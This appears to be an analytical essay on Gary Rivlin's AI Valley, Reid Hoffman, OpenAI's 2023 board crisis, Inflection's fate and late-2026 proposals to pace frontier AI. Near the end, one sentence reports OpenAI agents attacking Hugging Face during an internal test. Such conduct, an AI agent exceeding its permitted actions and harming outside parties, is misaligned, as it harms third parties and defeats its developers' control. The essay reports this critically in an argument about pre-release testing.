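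The test needs a number for AI, and Hoffman hasn't offered one. He told Raskin that the danger was "above zero" and rejected a 60 percent chance of extinction, which he attributed to Hinton. Poole (2025), in *Is AI a saviour or a demon?*, a review of *AI Valley*, gives Hinton's estimate as 10 percent, which Hoffman's objection to 60 percent doesn't address. Rivlin said on *Fresh Air* that cars kill 30,000 to 40,000 Americans a year, which is about one person in 10,000, or a little under one in a hundred over a lifetime. The surveyed researchers' median of 5 percent is roughly six times that lifetime risk, and car crashes don't threaten humanity with extinction. Unless the researchers are far too pessimistic, AI is among the risks that Hoffman says deserve extra protection. He still has to explain why that protection should never include slowing down.

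He also answers the doomers' main argument inconsistently. In late January 2025 he told Liedtke that "some version of superintelligence" already existed, and told the Council that it was not at all clear people would ever reach superintelligence. He probably meant different things by the word, but only the second meaning matters to people who fear a machine much smarter than its makers.

### What Hoffman stood to gain

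Hoffman had a financial interest in most of what he was defending. He was an early backer of OpenAI, and he praised its head, Altman, to Cowen as one of the good people to lead on safety, because Altman involves others instead of acting like a messiah. Hoffman was also a Microsoft director, and Inflection, which he co-founded, had released Pi the week before he spoke to Cowen. In 2025 he announced Manas AI, which uses AI to discover drugs. Liedtke put Hoffman's wealth at an estimated $2.6 billion.

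Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that people often accused him of invoking competition with China "as an industrialist" who wanted to keep investing at speed. He said he was speaking for society and for American industry, and he thought the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had proved his point. DeepSeek is evidence that the competition is real, but not of Hoffman's motives. His donation to OpenAI in 2015 suggests that he believed in AI before it was profitable. It is little help in predicting how he would act if caution cost him money, because in 2023 his beliefs and his investments both favored going faster.

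Hoffman also told the Council that nobody outside the industry really understands AI, and that academics who find its scale frightening don't know how to deal with it. Hinton fits that argument poorly, because he worked at Google and left to warn people.

### Where Rivlin is cooler, and the charge of hagiography

Rivlin shares Hoffman's hopes for medicine and education, but on *Fresh Air* he said that people overstate the benefits. He does not believe that AI will close the divide between rich and poor countries. He then cited a study in Africa in which pupils who used AI tutors after school made two years' worth of progress in six weeks, and noted that 5 billion people have smartphones. Hoffman similarly argues that technology built for billions of people tends to reach them equally, since Apple's chief executive carries the same iPhone as an Uber driver. Rivlin didn't explain why he expects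 the divide to remain, but his example is compatible with that view, because poor countries could gain a great deal and still not catch up if rich ones gained too.

The two men differ more sharply over power. Rivlin said his biggest fear about AI may be how much power it gives to a few people, and that he wanted "more than just five people in a room" making the decisions. At the Council, a questioner cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that innovation tends to concentrate wealth unless political institutions prevent it. Hoffman answered that concentrated wealth was nothing new and that he knew of no good theory for building AI except through companies. He did want governments to work with those companies and auditors to check them.

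Poole, writing in the wealth magazine *Spear's*, thinks Rivlin is too kind to his main character. He says the book sometimes reads like "a hagiography of Hoffman," whom it describes as Silicon Valley's philosopher-king. He also objects that Rivlin takes Suleyman very seriously, although few people think Suleyman contributed much technically at DeepMind, and that Rivlin calls Hassabis "snide" for questioning Suleyman's skills.

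Rivlin's criticisms of the industry are only a partial defense. He faults it for putting money ahead of safety, but the people he named on *Fresh Air* were Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. He could still be soft on Hoffman, who introduced him to the industry. That softness matters because Hoffman also supplied the labels for the debate. A reader who meets Harris and Raskin through those labels could easily think they wanted nobody to build AI, when they mainly wanted companies to show that it was safe first. Poole's "sometimes" is fair, though, because Rivlin built the book around a company that Hoffman co-founded and that failed in the market, which would be an odd choice for a hagiographer.

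## Money and caution from the OpenAI board fight to 2026

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman. Rivlin tells the story as a fight over safety. According to Audioboom's notes on one of his radio interviews, the board alleged that Altman had given "short shrift" to trust and safety in favor of rapid growth. About 700 employees then threatened to quit a company worth some $90 billion, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire them all. Altman got his job back within five days.

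If Rivlin is right about the cause, the episode strongly supports his claim that safety takes "a distant second to making money." In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used the power the nonprofit structure gave them, and they lost in less than a week.

The cause of Altman's firing is in doubt. The board's announcement said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The next day Fortune (2023) called the reason unclear and mentioned tension between the nonprofit and the business as one early theory. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Altman's biographer Keach Hagey describes a year-long struggle over who should sit on the board and particular occasions when directors felt misled. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate blamed a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development, but OpenAI published only a summary of its findings. Helen Toner,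 one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On her account, the board's distrust was also a safety problem, since directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them. Even after Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people close to Altman, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* describes the firing as "mired in secrecy."

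The board's defeat is easier to explain. Fortune (2026) reports that Nadella pressed the directors to reverse their decision while announcing that Microsoft would take Altman and anyone who wanted to join him, and that the prospect of mass defections forced them to give in. The employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation close to the $90 billion Rivlin cites. But the board never gave them a safety reason to weigh against the money, so their revolt doesn't show whether they would have chosen money over safety. It does show that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI gave it little power once the staff could continue their work at Microsoft.

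Rivlin treats OpenAI's nonprofit structure as a safeguard that failed, while Hoffman sees it mostly as a source of tens of thousands of hours of trouble. In *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*, he told Goldman (2025) that donors could not supply the capital OpenAI needed, and that with foresight the founders would have made it a for-profit company from the start. He added that OpenAI was doing its best to keep its governance centered on its mission.

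### Inflection runs out of money

The five-day board fight left Nadella shaken, according to Fortune, and he wanted to hedge Microsoft's bet on OpenAI. His "Plan B" was Mustafa Suleyman, whose own company needed a way out.

Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion, and its chatbot, Pi, had millions of users. By early 2024, Rivlin writes, its founders realized that they needed another $2 billion for the next 12 months, more than the company had raised in total, and that the year after might take $4 billion or $6 billion. Microsoft, Google and Meta each had tens of billions of dollars in cash and could cover such costs without asking anyone for money. After giving up, one founder told Rivlin that he expected no consumer AI startup to succeed in the next five to ten years.

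Microsoft announced on March 19, 2024, that it had hired Suleyman. Robison (2024) covered the deal the same day in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection...*, whose full headline called it a "non-acquisition." The term fits because Microsoft did not formally buy Inflection. It paid roughly $650 million for access to Inflection's models and for legal protections, and hired much of the staff, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. What remained of Inflection turned to serving large companies. Hoffman told Goldman that the outcome was due to "market realities" and that the founders had concluded startups could not train such large models, at least in Inflection's part of the market.

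This may also have been a story about safety, because Suleyman was warning about AI while he built it. *Will Everyone Have a Personal AI?*, an episode page from No Priors, a podcast hosted by two investors, promotes both Pi and his then-forthcoming book *The Coming Wave*, on the political consequences of AI and biotechnology. Rivlin quotes him complaining that in technology and policy circles "head-in-the-sand is the default ideology." In May 2023 Suleyman told *Fortune* (2023) that there were many things Pi would not do, such as write code or school essays, and that this narrower design made it "hopefully a little bit more safe." *Fortune* asked whether a safe and deliberately dull chatbot was a good business.

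Inflection's end does not show that caution hurt the company financially. Its bills came from training and running large models, and a reckless company of the same size would have had the same bills. Character.AI's chatbots later drew lawsuits over harm to children, so excessive caution can hardly have held that company back, yet Rivlin told Info-Tech that Google spent billions of dollars essentially to hire back its two creators. Rivlin also does not describe a moment when Inflection had to choose between a safety measure and an investor's money.

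One detail does fit his claim. Less than two weeks before the Microsoft deal, Inflection announced a new model that it compared with GPT-4, and advertised its progress in coding. Ten months earlier, Suleyman had presented the inability to code as a safety feature. Inflection may have dropped the restriction because of competition, or because it decided that coding was harmless.

The failure is stronger evidence about who gets to make decisions. A founder who wants to be careful with the most powerful models needs the money to build them, and Suleyman could only go on building them as an employee of Microsoft. Rivlin expected others to follow. He told Info-Tech that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was predicting training costs of $100 billion by 2027, and Rivlin wondered whether a tech giant would inevitably buy Anthropic or OpenAI. At the end of 2026 both are still independent.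 Anthropic, which grew out of doubts about OpenAI's safety, has raised tens of billions of dollars, so a reputation for caution does not necessarily put investors off.

### Did the zoomers win in Paris?

Rivlin recalled to Info-Tech that Altman told the Senate in the spring of 2023 that he too had fears about AI and that the industry needed regulating, perhaps by a body like the one for nuclear power. Then, Rivlin said, the companies let trust and safety take "a backseat" to winning the race. In his summary of the book, he writes that by the start of 2025 "it was clear the zoomers had won."

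His main evidence is the international AI summit held in Paris that February, where he says the focus "had shifted entirely from safety and ethics to profit and speed." He quotes Vice President J.D. Vance as saying, "The AI revolution is not won by handwringing about safety." Vance actually said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," and added that it would be won by building. In Metacast's *Episode 835* (2025), a transcript of a podcast hosted by the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, Rivlin shortens the line to "Stop with the handwringing about AI" and dates the speech to early January. Both versions convey Vance's point, but the speech itself is the better source for a quotation.

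Rivlin writes that the United States and Britain refused to sign "a non-binding declaration on AI safety." He is right that it was non-binding and that neither country signed, but safety was only one of several subjects in the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which also covered access to the technology, jobs and energy use. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. If its stated objection was sincere, however, the British government wanted a tougher text on some of the dangers, and its refusal was not much of a victory for people who want no rules.

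The American refusal supports Rivlin's claim much better, since Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. But "entirely" is too strong, because a panel of scientists backed by some 30 governments had written a long report on AI safety for the same summit.

President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI within a day of taking office. The repeal is better evidence than anything said in Paris because it removed actual obligations. But it reflects who was in power in January 2025, and governments change their policies. By May 2026, a *Fortune* headline described Washington as suddenly warming to AI regulation.

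### The "real agenda"

Rivlin said on *Fresh Air* that accelerationists regard anything that stands in AI's way as bad, and often justify this by competition with China. The rushed transcript then has him say "We can have new rules in the way," which makes little sense. Michigan Public's edited highlights of the interview, *'AI Valley' author worries there's 'so much power in the hands of few people'*, have "no rules." Rivlin thinks the accelerationists' real motive is to make hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of dollars unchecked. He named Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos, and said that "a few million dollars" was a cheap price for a friend in the White House. But Rivlin himself told Info-Tech that Musk put far more than that, about $250 million, into the 2024 election.

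Musk is also an awkward example because, although he has plenty of financial reasons to court a president, he has not consistently argued against slowing AI down. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. In 2024 he supported a California bill, opposed by most of the industry, that would have imposed safety duties on the largest AI developers.

Rivlin partly accepts the argument about competition with China, even though he regards it as a cover for the pursuit of profit. According to Metacast, he told Gingrich that China planned to dominate AI by 2030 and was "nipping at America's heels." If so, the argument may be sound even when the person making it stands to get rich. Rivlin doesn't try to distinguish the two motives by looking at cases where they conflict, such as selling advanced chips to Chinese laboratories, which makes money for American companies but helps China compete.

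Much of the accelerationists' case has nothing to do with China. Fortune (2023) reported that during the OpenAI crisis the investor Marc Andreessen, one of their best-known spokesmen, posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism, and treated the fight as one between accelerationists and doomers. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published a month earlier, he had argued that if AI is slowed, people will die whom a better AI could have saved. The Last Invention's *EP 8* (2025), a podcast episode with interviews of Hoffman and the movement's pseudonymous founder, Beff Jezos, covers a more careful version of the argument, which weighs the risks to human survival together. AI adds some risks but may reduce others, such as pandemics, by more than it adds, in which case delaying it would make humanity less safe overall.

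The portfolio argument is a serious answer to the doomers, and a person with no money in AI could hold it. It depends on how much risk AI adds and how much it removes, and nobody knows either well. If AI's own risk is as high as 5 percent, the median in surveys of researchers, AI would have to remove a great deal of other danger to reduce the total. Delay also does less harm than the argument suggests if the time is used to make AI safer, since the benefits would still arrive later. Andreessen's point is strongest for people who are ill now, because those benefits may come too late for them.

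### Modest rules and outside testers

Rivlin wants light regulation of AI. Sandbox Labs AI's account of his April 2025 talk places him among the bloomers and quotes him asking for "modest regulations, modest rules." That matches what he told Info-Tech, where he also said that he did not want the government micromanaging innovation.

Rivlin bases his proposal on Biden's executive order, which he describes as requiring a company with a cutting-edge model to hire outsiders to red team it before release and share what they found with the government. The order required developers of the largest models to report the results of their red teaming, but it didn't require them to use outside testers, so Rivlin's proposal is somewhat stricter than the policy he thinks he is defending. Outside testers are an improvement because a company's own staff have a reason to finish on schedule. Rivlin would also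 like policies on surveillance and warfare, and he told *Fresh Air* that historians and sociologists should help develop the models.

One of his arguments for all this is that it would benefit the companies themselves. At the April talk he said that people won't use personal agents they don't trust, and that railroads were once very dangerous until "the government stepped in, created rules, and people embraced it." Audioboom's notes on another broadcast also include cars in the comparison. He told Gingrich that some AI disaster was inevitable and that it would be sad if the disaster put people off a promising technology.

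But Americans embraced trains and cars long before the main federal safety rules. Congress first required air brakes and automatic couplers on trains in 1893, when Americans were already making hundreds of millions of rail journeys a year. It passed the main federal law on vehicle safety in 1966, when most households already had a car. The rules saved many lives, but they came after the public had accepted both technologies. The same seems to be happening with AI, which more than a billion people now use although polls find widespread fear of it. Companies can evidently sell a product that people distrust, so self-interest won't lead them to accept regulation as easily as Rivlin hopes, and preventing harm is the better argument for rules.

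Railroads and cars also became safer through accidents, each small enough for society to survive and learn from. That works for most of the dangers Rivlin cares about, but doomers fear an accident that nobody would survive. Testing before public release also has a gap, because AI can do harm during the tests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test inside the company at the time, so a rule about released products would have come too late.

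### Pacing the frontier, November 2026

Everything Rivlin is known to have said about who won dates from 2025. Audioboom posted episodes of John Batchelor's radio show with him in May and August 2026, but they are probably repeats. Rivlin's web page for the book dates the interview to May 14, 2025, and Audioboom's notes for one August episode closely follow Batchelor's introduction in *The Trillion Dollar A.I. Race (with Gary Rivlin)*. Both call Hoffman a polymath. The appearances listed on Rivlin's page end in June 2025, so he could not have been responding in any of them to what the companies announced on November 30, 2026.

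That day, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

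Amodei calls the six-week training delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' training continue in the meantime. The estimate is a good argument for rules that bind everyone, but it is weak evidence about Amodei's sincerity, since a company can make a real sacrifice and still change almost nothing while its rivals carry on.

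Amodei wants such rules. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes his essay as a sequel to one from September that called for a slowdown. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), lists the essay's five principles for legislation, which include testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Rivlin had accused the industry of neglecting safety, but his modest rules would cover roughly the testing and auditing, so Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, was now asking for more regulation than he was.

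He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Accelerationists make the same argument about China, but he has just slowed his own company down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's reply that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The project therefore argues that the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

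OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

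Less than two years after Paris, two of the most important companies in the race were talking about limits, which Rivlin's zoomers would not have wanted. Rivlin's claim that money outranks safety is harder to refute. Anthropic has accepted a delay of weeks. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he believes it can, so Anthropic continues to build it. OpenAI's limits would not restrict it until its competitors agreed to them, and WNYC Studios reports that OpenAI planned to sell shares to the public in 2026.
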